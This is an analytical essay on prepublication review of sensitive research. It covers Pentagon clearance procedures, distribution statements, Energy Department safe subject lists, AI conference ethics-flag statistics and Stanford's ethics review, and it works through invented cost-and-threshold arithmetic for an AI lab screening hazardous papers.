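Suppose a company wins a contract to use AI to find software flaws. It hires a university to develop the training method, while its own engineers test the system on code from a military aircraft. The contracting officer could designate the university's part as fundamental research and leave the company's part under the clause. The university could then publish its method whenever it liked. The company would need approval to publish its test results, and so would any joint paper that included them.

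This arrangement protects the aircraft. But a criminal who wants to break into hospital computers would care far more about the training method, and nobody has to review that. The department asks whether a project involves sensitive military information. An AI lab that copied the fundamental research designation would instead have to ask whether the results could help somebody cause harm, which is much harder to answer at the start of a project.

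### From the author to the Pentagon

A contractor that needs permission tells the contracting officer what it wants to release, in what medium and why, at least ten business days before the planned date. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's reply, and the contractor cannot publish until the officer approves.

The officer's decision may not be final. According to the Department of War's *Publication Security Review* (2021), the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review handles the mandatory review of official government and defence industry work before release. The Department of Defense's *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2014) sets out the office's procedures, and a broader Department of Defense instruction (2019) sets the policy on clearing information for the public. The Department of War's running list of current instructions, *DoW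 Issuances* (September 2026), shows that the department has amended both documents, most recently in February 2022, but has not replaced either.

In the 2017 text of the procedures, the author's own part of the department reviews the paper first. Staff there confirm that it reflects the organisation's position and contains nothing classified or otherwise controlled. They must also consider whether an adversary could combine it with other public information to work out something secret. This step is easy to underestimate because each fact in a paper may be harmless on its own.

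A government official authorized to speak for the office then signs a request form. Contractors may not sign it, so a company scientist needs a government sponsor willing to recommend the paper for release. Every paper that reaches the review office already has one official supporter.

The office accepts only the full and final text. An abstract that will appear before the paper needs its own clearance, and clearing the abstract does not clear the paper. Authors must submit:

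- speeches and briefings at least 5 working days before the event
- ordinary papers and articles at least 10 working days before they need an answer
- technical papers at least 15 working days before
- books at least 30 working days before, and before sending them to a publisher

These periods don't fit well with the disclosure clause. A company that gives its contracting officer the minimum ten business days' notice misses the 15 days that the review office wants for a technical paper. If the officer took ten days and then sent the paper on, the authors would need 25 working days, or five weeks, plus any time for the sponsoring office's own checks.

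### Four possible answers

The office can clear a paper outright, sometimes requiring a disclaimer that the views are the author's. It can clear the paper with recommendations that the author may ignore, such as correcting an obvious error. It can also clear the paper as amended, with red brackets around the passages the author must delete, or refuse clearance.

Amendments are binding, and an author who ignores one loses clearance for the whole paper. Reviewers should suggest replacement wording when they can. Google's reviewers also asked for changes to wording, but some authors had trouble finding out which objections were serious. The Pentagon's office avoids at least that confusion by separating advice from binding amendments.

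The person who requested the review has 60 days to appeal in writing against a deletion or a refusal, and must explain why the department should release the information. The office tries to settle appeals at the lowest practical level. If it can't, a senior administrative official decides. That official is still part of the department, but Timnit Gebru had no comparable appeal. Her managers would not even send her the objections to her paper.

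Clearance only permits release. The office that sent the paper in remains responsible for deciding whether to publish it.

### Which papers go up

Many of the department's papers never reach the central office, because the head of each part of the department can clear anything outside six categories. The head may delegate that power to the "lowest level competent to evaluate the content". Companies could adopt that wording unchanged. It assigns decisions according to knowledge of the subject, whereas most approval systems assign them by seniority.

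Two of the six categories depend on the author. One covers senior officials in the Washington area who write about sensitive political or military topics. The other covers employees whom the public would take for official spokespeople because of their rank, position or expertise. Author-based triggers are rare in the AI procedures, but they make some sense there too, because readers treat a chief executive's prediction about AI as information about the company's plans, while the same prediction from an intern might go unnoticed.

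Three more categories concern the reaction a paper may cause. A paper goes to a higher level of review if it might attract national or international interest, if it affects security policy, foreign relations or current negotiations, or if other agencies might object to it. Like much of Google's list of sensitive topics, these categories are mostly about embarrassment and diplomacy. "National interest" is also so broad that it could cover most ambitious papers.

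The last category covers technical data that may be "militarily critical". The definition lists topics including new weapons, military operations, nuclear weapons effects, defence against chemical and biological attack, military uses of space, cyberspace and computer security. The head of any part of the department can add a current topic. An AI paper on finding software flaws would easily match the list because it concerns computer security.

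A paper that matches the list goes to the central office only if it also contains data that might need limited distribution and no official has yet decided who may receive it. Without these conditions, every paper about computers would go to the Pentagon.

### Statements A to F

A distribution statement is a standard label on a document that specifies who may receive it. The Department of War last reissued its instruction on these labels in January 2023.

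| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
| B | U.S. government agencies |
| C | U.S. government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Department of Defense and its U.S. contractors |
| E | The Department of Defense only |
| F | Only those whom the controlling office, or a higher defence authority, approves |

Statements B to E also include a reason, a date and the office that handles requests from everybody else. An unclassified document can carry any of these statements.

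The letters are not in order of how restrictive they are. C allows more readers than B because it adds contractors. B and D each allow readers the other excludes. An engineer at NASA could read a B document but not a D document, and the reverse is true for a missile manufacturer. The label depends on both which agencies need the document and whether companies do.

The labels are a form of managed access that takes little administration. IBBIS, the non-profit that holds the restricted toxin data, examines each applicant individually, while an official who chooses D admits a whole class of organisations at once. No committee has to review applicants afterwards, but the admitted group includes any dishonest employee of a defence contractor. A label like D would suit an AI lab's paper on defending against a common attack, which hundreds of security teams need, but it would suit working attack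 code much less well.

The labels also help to define fundamental research. Under its June 2026 rules, the Department of War treats technical information as controlled if it has a military or space use and would qualify for any statement from B to F. A fundamental project cannot involve such information, so an officer who designates a project as fundamental is predicting that everything in it will qualify for statement A.

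### Subjects that are safe in advance

The Department of Energy runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment it is created. A physicist at Los Alamos could therefore include classified information in a paper without realising it, so classification staff have to check papers before release.

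Most of what a large laboratory writes has nothing to do with weapons, so Los Alamos keeps a list of designated unclassified subject areas. Classification experts study a subject once, set its boundaries and decide that work inside them cannot contain secrets. An author whose paper falls entirely within a designated area can cite that area and skip the classification review. Other checks, such as a manager's approval, still apply.

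The list is roughly the reverse of Google's list of sensitive topics, so a harmless paper on a subject missing from it waits for a reviewer. For hazard screening, that is usually a better mistake than letting a hazardous paper through. The wait also gives researchers a reason to ask for new areas to be added, which keeps the list up to date, whereas nobody at Google had much reason to propose another sensitive topic.

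A safe list still relies on the author to notice when a paper crosses a boundary. Research on fusion energy, for example, can come close to the physics of hydrogen bombs, and a physicist might follow an interesting result across the line without noticing. A subject can also become hazardous after it is listed. An AI lab in 2015 could reasonably have listed protein modelling as safe, but Microsoft's toxin study shows why the lab would later have needed to remove it. Each entry should have an expiry date, after which the experts must review it again.

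*Disclosure of information* (CustomsMobile, 1994) reproduces an Energy Department clause for university nuclear technology research that could produce classified information but probably won't. In it, both sides state that they expect the work to stay unclassified. If either side changes its mind during the work, it must notify the other.

The defence disclosure clause has no such step for fundamental research that takes an unexpected turn. The officer makes one determination, and after that everyone relies on the periodic checks under Directive 189. The Energy Department's version looks like the better model because AI projects often change direction. It requires one sentence in an agreement and gives a student who finds something alarming an obvious person to tell.

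### What a fast lane buys

Suppose a laboratory produces 1,000 papers a year and has two reviewers with 3,600 working hours between them. If they read everything, they have 3.6 hours for each paper, barely enough to read a long technical paper once and think of an objection. If 850 papers qualify for a fast lane, the reviewers have 24 hours for each of the other 150, enough to check what is already public, talk to the authors and suggest a version that leaves out the dangerous part.

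Researchers also avoid weeks of waiting on the 850 papers, which affects safety indirectly. Those who lose three weeks on every harmless paper learn to treat review as an obstacle, and they will describe their next paper as blandly as they can. They are more likely to take review seriously if it is rare.

The drawback is that no specialist reads the 850. Defence officials accept this for fundamental research partly because the department depends on universities for ideas and trained scientists, and so openness has military value too. AI companies have a similar interest in openness, though much of the benefit of a published paper goes to their competitors.

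| Question | Research under the disclosure clause | Papers for the Pentagon's review office | Energy laboratories with safe subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raises the flag? | The clause itself, unless the project is fundamental research | A prominent author, a sensitive subject or likely public interest | A paper that is not entirely inside a designated area |
| Who assesses first? | The contracting officer | The author's own office | The author |
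| Who decides? | The contracting officer | The review office, with an appeal inside the department | Classification staff, for papers outside the areas |
| What happens if nobody acts? | The paper stays unpublished | The paper stays unpublished | Papers inside an area need no classification review; others wait |
| How long does it take? | Ten business days' notice, with no deadline for a reply | 15 working days' notice for technical papers, with no deadline for a reply | No wait for classification staff if the paper is inside an area |

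### Objections and replies

The obvious objection to this review is that it causes delay. Authors must keep to the periods in the instruction, but the office may take longer if a paper is complex or needs another agency's opinion. It may also return a paper unread if the author has allowed too little time. The department can fairly answer that a paper on satellites may concern several agencies, and that no reviewer knows on the first day how many will have to read it.

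The rule about final texts is harder to defend in AI research. Authors often revise a conference paper until the night of the deadline, and this rule would require them to finish three weeks earlier. A small late edit can add a dangerous detail, as reviewers say, but they could read a nearly finished draft and then check only the changes, which takes a few minutes with ordinary software.

It is hard to tell how serious the delays are because the 2017 instruction does not require the office to publish how many papers it reviews, how long reviews take or how many papers it refuses. An AI lab could easily improve on this by publishing its median waiting time, which would reveal nothing about the papers.

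Another objection is that reviewers will be overcautious. They can expect serious consequences for clearing a paper that later helps an enemy, but probably none for deleting a harmless paragraph. The test for combined information makes this worse, because a reviewer with enough imagination can connect almost any fact to a secret. The test will probably get harder to apply as AI systems get better at assembling scattered public facts, since reviewers will have to assume a more capable reader.

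The red brackets and the right of appeal help in part, because they encourage reviewers to delete a passage rather than refuse the paper. They work better for officials than for contractors, because only the person who requests the review can appeal, and contractors cannot sign the request. A company scientist would presumably have to persuade the sponsoring office to appeal.

Universities particularly object to unclear rules because a mistake can disrupt their work. American export controls generally exempt the results of fundamental research, but a university that accepts a restriction on publishing can lose the exemption. It may then need government licences before some foreign students can work on the project. Students also need to publish their theses. A clause that a defence company considers routine can therefore prevent a physics department from signing a contract.

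The clause often reaches universities through subcontracts. A main contractor must put a similar requirement into each of its subcontracts, and subcontractors must send their requests through the main contractor. If a university believes that its share of the work is fundamental, it needs a written determination from an officer with whom it has no direct contract. The main contractor may be slow to request one, especially if it wants to keep the results from competitors.

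The rules provide a remedy, since the officer must negotiate with "the contractor and research performer" before making a determination. A university that insists on this before signing gets a written answer. That answer should hold even if a later president withdraws Directive 189, because it rests on the directive as it stood on the date of the award. But the timing is awkward for a university that joins months after the main contract is signed.

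The recent reorganisation of the purchasing rules hasn't helped. The law firm Wiley explains in *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026) that the department began replacing its rules in February 2026 through temporary orders, with formal rulemaking to follow. It moved the cybersecurity requirements from part 204 to part 240, where the disclosure clause now also sits under its old number. The department revised part 240 in June and again in July, the second time to cover matters such as cybersecurity certification (Department of War, 2026).

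The clause has barely changed. The June version is still dated October 2016, and its wording matches *Disclosure of Information* (2016) on the official acquisition website. A university lawyer who learned the rule ten years ago still knows it, but may need to find where the department has put it.

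## Conference ethics review and the arithmetic of thresholds

The Pentagon's review office does not have to publish how many papers it reviews or refuses, and AI companies have released almost no such figures about their own papers. Since 2020, however, several AI conferences have reported how many papers their reviewers flagged, and sometimes how often two reviewers disagreed about the same paper. A lab needs both figures to set a threshold.

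Conference ethics flags cover much more than dangerous research. At NeurIPS, the large AI conference, reviewers can also flag a paper for missing consent, biased data or copyright violations. In 2023 they flagged 395 main-track papers, including 91 for privacy and security and 76 for potentially harmful applications, according to NeurIPS. The counts are therefore better evidence about how flagging works than about how much AI research is dangerous.

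### From the checklist to the programme chairs

Authors submit a checklist with their paper on subjects such as reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. Technical reviewers then judge the paper. Any of them can flag it for ethics review, and so can the area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers.

According to the NeurIPS (2026) call for volunteers, each ethics reviewer took up to five papers, either between 6 and 20 July or in an emergency period that ran until 13 August. Ethics reviewers point out risks and suggest remedies, but only the programme committee accepts or rejects papers. It rejects a paper on ethical grounds only in rare cases, for a gross violation of the conference's code of ethics. In 2021 the most serious cases went up to the ethics review chairs and the programme chairs, who decided them together.

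An unflagged paper goes ahead on its technical reviews alone, so the first tier depends on volunteer reviewers noticing an ethical problem while they check the mathematics.

### How many papers reach each stage

In the 2020 pilot, NeurIPS sent a flagged paper to ethics reviewers only if it also had strong technical reviews. Thirteen papers qualified. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic data set, according to the chairs' account in the Computational Complexity blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021). The blog's author complained that outsiders could not tell which criteria had led to the four rejections.

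The next year NeurIPS reviewed every flagged paper, however weak technically, because the chairs wanted to educate authors as well as screen papers. Bengio, Raji and colleagues report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that eight papers were conditionally accepted and that all eight later got in. The chairs rejected one paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. So 9 of 265 flags, about 3%, led to conditional acceptance or rejection.

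| Year | Submitted | Flagged | Given an ethics review | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | – | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | about 250 | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 (5.5%) | – | – | – |
| 2025 | 21,575 | – | – | – | – |

A dash marks a number missing from the conference's yearly summaries. The rows for 2022 to 2024 include a separate track for papers on data sets, while the other rows cover only the main track. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) counted 500 flags, but a year later NeurIPS gave the revised total of 474 without explaining the difference. Luccioni and colleagues also confirmed problems in 31 of 81 flagged data set papers, and the ethics chairs recommended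 rejection or conditional acceptance for four of these.

A change to the review form may explain much of the fall in the flag rate in 2023, which the chairs took as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without saying what was wrong, and they did so for 80 main-track papers. In 2023 they had to name at least one area of concern. Excluding those 80 papers, the main track's flag rate rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023. Any lab that changes its questionnaire should expect the number of flags to rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the papers.

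In its 2025 fact sheet, NeurIPS listed 641 ethics reviewers but not the number of flags. If each reviewer took five papers and every paper had two reviewers, they could have handled about 1,600 papers, or 7% of submissions. Under the same assumptions, the 377 ethics reviewers listed for 2024 could have handled about 940 papers, slightly fewer than the 958 flagged that year.

Flags also rose at ICLR, another leading AI conference, from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, according to a search of public reviews in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026). ICLR says it saved time in 2023 by starting with papers whose average technical score was above 4.5 out of 10. This makes sense for a conference, which has no power over a paper after rejecting it. A company could not save time in the same way, because a scientifically weak paper can still contain a working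 attack.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs conferences on language technology, adds a tier between the initial flag and full ethics review. According to ACL, its ethics chairs look at each flagged paper and send on only those that need a full review. In 2024, reviewers flagged 391 papers and the chairs chose 75 for full review, according to the chairs' figures in ACL's *2024Q3 Reports*. Of the 56 that received a verdict, one had no issue, 24 had minor issues, 27 had major ones, and the committee recommended rejecting four, so the specialists spent very little time on false alarms. Nobody seems to have checked the other 316 papers a second time, so the chairs may have dismissed a few that needed full review.

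### Whether reviewers agree about risk

Bengio and colleagues found that 97% of the flagged papers in 2021 had a flag from only one reviewer. As an experiment that year, the conference also had two separate committees review the same 882 papers. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers and those on the other flagged 22, but the two groups had only three papers in common.

If reviewers had flagged papers at random, both committees would have flagged the same paper about 0.6 times on average (23 × 22 ÷ 882), so the flags carried some information. Still, a paper that one committee flagged had only about a one in seven chance of being flagged by the other.

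Biologists use the same kind of overlap to estimate how many fish in a lake they have not caught. Here the method gives 23 × 22 ÷ 3, or roughly 170 papers that some committee would have flagged. The two committees together found 42 of them. The estimate is shaky because it rests on three papers and includes false alarms. But a lab could easily run this test by sending a random tenth of its papers to two sets of reviewers who don't talk to each other.

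Ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often. When two of them read the same paper, both saw a problem in about 39% of cases, neither did in about 35%, and they split in about 26%, compared with the 50% expected if each had tossed a coin. They disagreed in about 35% of cases over whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue.

Some false alarms had little to do with ethics. Reviewers flagged papers for badly presented results, or for plagiarism, which was a matter for the programme chairs. In 2022 the chairs examined 115 flagged papers for which nobody had named an issue, and found no apparent ethical problem in 103. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, which discussed ways to add ethics review in 2024, notes that somebody could also abuse a flag to delay a paper.

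Reviewers also missed papers. Late in the 2021 process the chairs searched all submissions for keywords and found unflagged work on surveillance, on generating faces and voices, and on data sets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. They did the same in 2022. A keyword search is a crude list-based trigger, but it avoids misses caused by reviewers' fatigue or their assumption that somebody else will raise the issue.

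### What authors do with a flag

Nishi and colleagues found later public versions of 446 flagged ICLR papers that had been rejected or withdrawn. In 217 of them, the authors had made no visible change related to the concern. In 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph about limitations. Only 76 (17%) had changes to methods or procedures, such as removing identifying details or restricting access to data.

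The team also read 25 complete review histories. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview said peer review was closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

The 17% may understate the influence of flags, since the study could not include projects that authors abandoned. If false alarms were as common at ICLR as at NeurIPS, some authors who changed nothing were probably right. But false alarms don't easily explain the pattern of concession and retreat. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit. A company could do this automatically by keeping the flag attached to the project when the title or author list changes.

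### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University tried ethics review at an earlier stage than conference submission. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the university's Ethics and Society Review, which examines proposals for AI grants that a university institute wants to fund. The institute releases no money until the review is complete.

Applicants write a statement on the risks to society and how they will reduce them. Two panellists from different fields read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The organisers use the scores to decide which proposals to discuss and which applicants must respond, but never show them to the applicants. Hiding the scores is a useful precaution, because authors who know the cut-off can write to stay just below it.

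Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers required them to explain what they would do about the risk. This would improve any hazard form, since a promise to remove a data set is much easier to check than a low estimate of risk.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for a response on 16, including all six large ones. It eventually supported every proposal. One team wanted to develop a noninvasive way to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could misuse. After meeting with a chair, the researchers promised to explain the privacy protections in every paper from the project.

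Of the 23 lead researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These answers may be biased in the review's favour, because some applicants had chosen the programme partly for its ethics review. The 58% also isn't directly comparable to the 17% at ICLR, which outsiders measured by comparing texts. Still, a researcher can change a plan far more easily than a finished experiment, so the early review probably had more effect.

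### Three manuscripts in 16,000

Biology journals have screened submissions specifically for hazard and found very little. In 2003, a group of 32 editors agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) compiles the results. The American Society for Microbiology's journals sent three manuscripts from a sample of 16,000 for extra biosecurity review. Nature Publishing Group identified 28 papers with dual-use potential among 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason.

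*One Study, Two Paths* reports a survey by scientists at a US government institute in which 7.7% of the 155 life science journals that replied had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor thought such a policy would mean using two methods of peer review.

Low counts could mean that hazardous papers are rare, that editors are bad at spotting them, or that scientists don't submit them. If even one manuscript in a thousand was hazardous, the microbiology journals received 16 in that sample and gave further review to no more than three. Rappert suspects the review process is at fault, partly because American spending on biodefence research had grown enormously without a large increase in flagged papers. Nobody can settle the question without rereading a sample of the papers that passed.

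| Question | NeurIPS | Stanford's review | Biology journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raises the flag? | A reviewer's or area chair's concern | A high concern score from a panellist | An editor's or reviewer's concern |
| Who assesses first? | Technical reviewers | Two panellists from different fields | Editors and ordinary reviewers |
| Who decides? | The programme committee | The funding programme, on the panel's advice | The editors |
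| What happens if nobody acts? | The paper goes ahead on its technical reviews | The money stays with the institute | The paper goes through ordinary review |
| How long does it take? | About two weeks for most ethics reviews in 2026, within a process of about four months | No limit published | No limit reported |

### An invented lab with 2,000 papers

None of these bodies has measured how many hazardous papers it misses, so the effect of a threshold is easiest to see with invented numbers.

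Suppose a company's researchers write 2,000 papers a year, of which 10 are hazardous. Authors fill out a checklist that catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 1,990 (199 papers). Specialists therefore receive 207 papers, of which 8, or fewer than 4%, are hazardous.

The checklist gives the right answer for about 90% of papers, but only a small share of its flags are correct. Harmless papers are so much more common than hazardous ones that a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the hazardous papers do. If 50 of the papers were hazardous, 17% of the flags would be correct.

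The specialists then send the executives 90% of the hazardous papers they see and 5% of the harmless ones. That comes to about 17 papers, of which about 7 are hazardous. Averaged over many years, the checklist misses two of the 10 hazardous papers and the specialists miss 0.8.

The company might decide that missing two hazardous papers at the first step is too many and write a stricter checklist that catches 95% of hazardous papers but flags 30% of harmless ones.

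| | First checklist | Stricter checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous papers flagged | 8 | 9.5 |
| Harmless papers flagged | 199 | 597 |
| Specialists' time, at five hours a paper | 1,035 hours | about 3,030 hours |
| Papers that reach executives | about 17 | about 38 |
| Hazardous papers among them | 7.2 | 8.55 |

The company has spent about 2,000 more hours, slightly more than one person's working year, to catch 1.35 more hazardous papers. That is almost 1,500 hours for each additional paper, compared with about 144 hours for each paper caught with the first checklist. A manager who looked only at the average under the stricter checklist, about 355 hours per paper, would not notice how much time the additional papers took.

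The stricter checklist also causes problems for executives. It lowers the share of hazardous papers among those that reach them from 42% to 22%, and people who see mostly false alarms tend to start approving things quickly.

The workload can get much worse just before a conference deadline, when many researchers finish their papers. If 150 flagged papers arrived in one fortnight, reading them would take 750 hours, enough to occupy nine or ten specialists full time. The company would have to delay the papers, skim them, or hire people it doesn't need for the rest of the year.

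### Shared blind spots and careful wording

Specialists are probably worse at judging the extra papers than the original ones, though the example assumes they are equally good at both. The 1.5 hazardous papers that only the stricter checklist flags are the less obvious ones. They may describe a danger that nobody at the company has thought about, in which case the specialists may clear them too. If specialists recognise only 30% of these papers, the stricter checklist catches 0.45 more hazardous papers a year, at more than 4,400 hours each.

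Both tiers can also raise a false alarm about the same paper. The author filling out the form and then the specialist might flag a paper because its title contains "attack", even though it describes a harmless test on a toy system. If specialists escalated 20% of harmless papers instead of 5%, the executives would get 47 papers under the first checklist, and still only 7 of them would be hazardous.

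Specialists have trouble detecting a blind spot they all share. If the same specialists later audit the papers that passed, they will repeat their mistakes and report that the system is working. The audit needs to include someone with a different background, as Stanford's panel does.

Authors can defeat a checklist more deliberately. Suppose authors learn that certain answers lead to three weeks of questions, and half of those who would have raised a flag answer differently. The specialists then receive about 104 papers, 4 of them hazardous, and 3.6 hazardous papers reach the executives instead of 7.2.

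Nothing in the company's records would look wrong, because the queue would be half as long and about 4% of flags would still turn out to be justified. The damage could be greater than this, since someone writing a hazardous paper has more reason to choose words carefully than someone writing a harmless one. A company that sees its flags fall should check some unflagged papers before treating the drop as an improvement.

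### When the expensive threshold is right

If a specialist's time costs $150 an hour, the stricter checklist costs about $300,000 a year more than the first one, or $220,000 for each extra hazardous paper caught, not counting the delay to about 400 more harmless papers. Most hazardous papers would never lead to harm, and stopping some of the others would achieve nothing because a rival would publish the same result. If stopping a hazardous paper prevents an attack in one case in 100, the attack must do at least $22 million of damage to justify the checklist's cost.

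An engineered pandemic would cost vastly more than that, and a serious attack on a hospital network might, but many other misuses would not. The stricter checklist is therefore easy to justify for some subjects and wasteful for the rest.

Suppose 200 of the 2,000 papers concern biology or computer security, and 8 of the 10 hazardous papers are among them. Using the stricter checklist only for those 200 would add about 40 flags and 200 hours of work, and catch 1.08 more hazardous papers. That is 80% of the benefit of using it for every paper, with a tenth of the extra work. The other two hazardous papers would face only the ordinary checklist, so this works only if the company has guessed correctly where the hazards are. A fast lane depends on the same guess, but this approach is safer because every paper still gets some check.

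To make this comparison, a company has to admit that any threshold, written or unwritten, will let some hazardous papers through.

### Programs that read every paper

Automated screening could change the arithmetic, since a program can read all 2,000 papers for much less than one specialist would cost. NeurIPS has tested such programs for purposes other than detecting hazards.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 trial in which authors volunteered 234 papers for an assistant built on a language model to check against the author checklist. A trial with volunteers suits a tool meant to help authors, but it would be a poor test of a hazard screener because authors with something to hide would not volunteer.

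In 2026 NeurIPS used Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, on 969 papers in its position paper track. Pangram divides a paper into sections and flags any section it considers more than 75% likely to contain machine-written text. It flagged every section of 273 papers (28%), a number the organisers found surprisingly high. They warned that a score of 100%, with every section flagged, did not mean that AI had written every word.

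Pangram gives every paper a score, so organisers can count how many papers each threshold would flag before choosing one, which a tick box doesn't allow. A lab with a hazard score for each paper could do the same, and could set the threshold to match the hours its specialists have. From the scores alone, though, the lab could learn only how many papers it would have to read. To learn how many hazards it would catch, it would need a set of papers that people had already judged, including some hazardous ones.

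If the invented company adds a program as accurate as its first checklist, it can flag a paper whenever either one flags it. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss a hazardous paper 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Together they flag 9.6 of the 10 hazardous papers and about 378 harmless ones. This catches more hazardous papers than the stricter checklist, flags fewer harmless ones, and saves specialists about 1,100 hours.

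The advantage disappears if the program makes the same mistakes as the authors. It very likely will if it reads only the abstract and the hazard form, because the authors wrote both. The program should read the full paper, including the appendix and code, without seeing the authors' answers. The company could test the program on a mix of ordinary papers and old papers with known hazards, and count how many hazardous papers it finds that the checklist missed.
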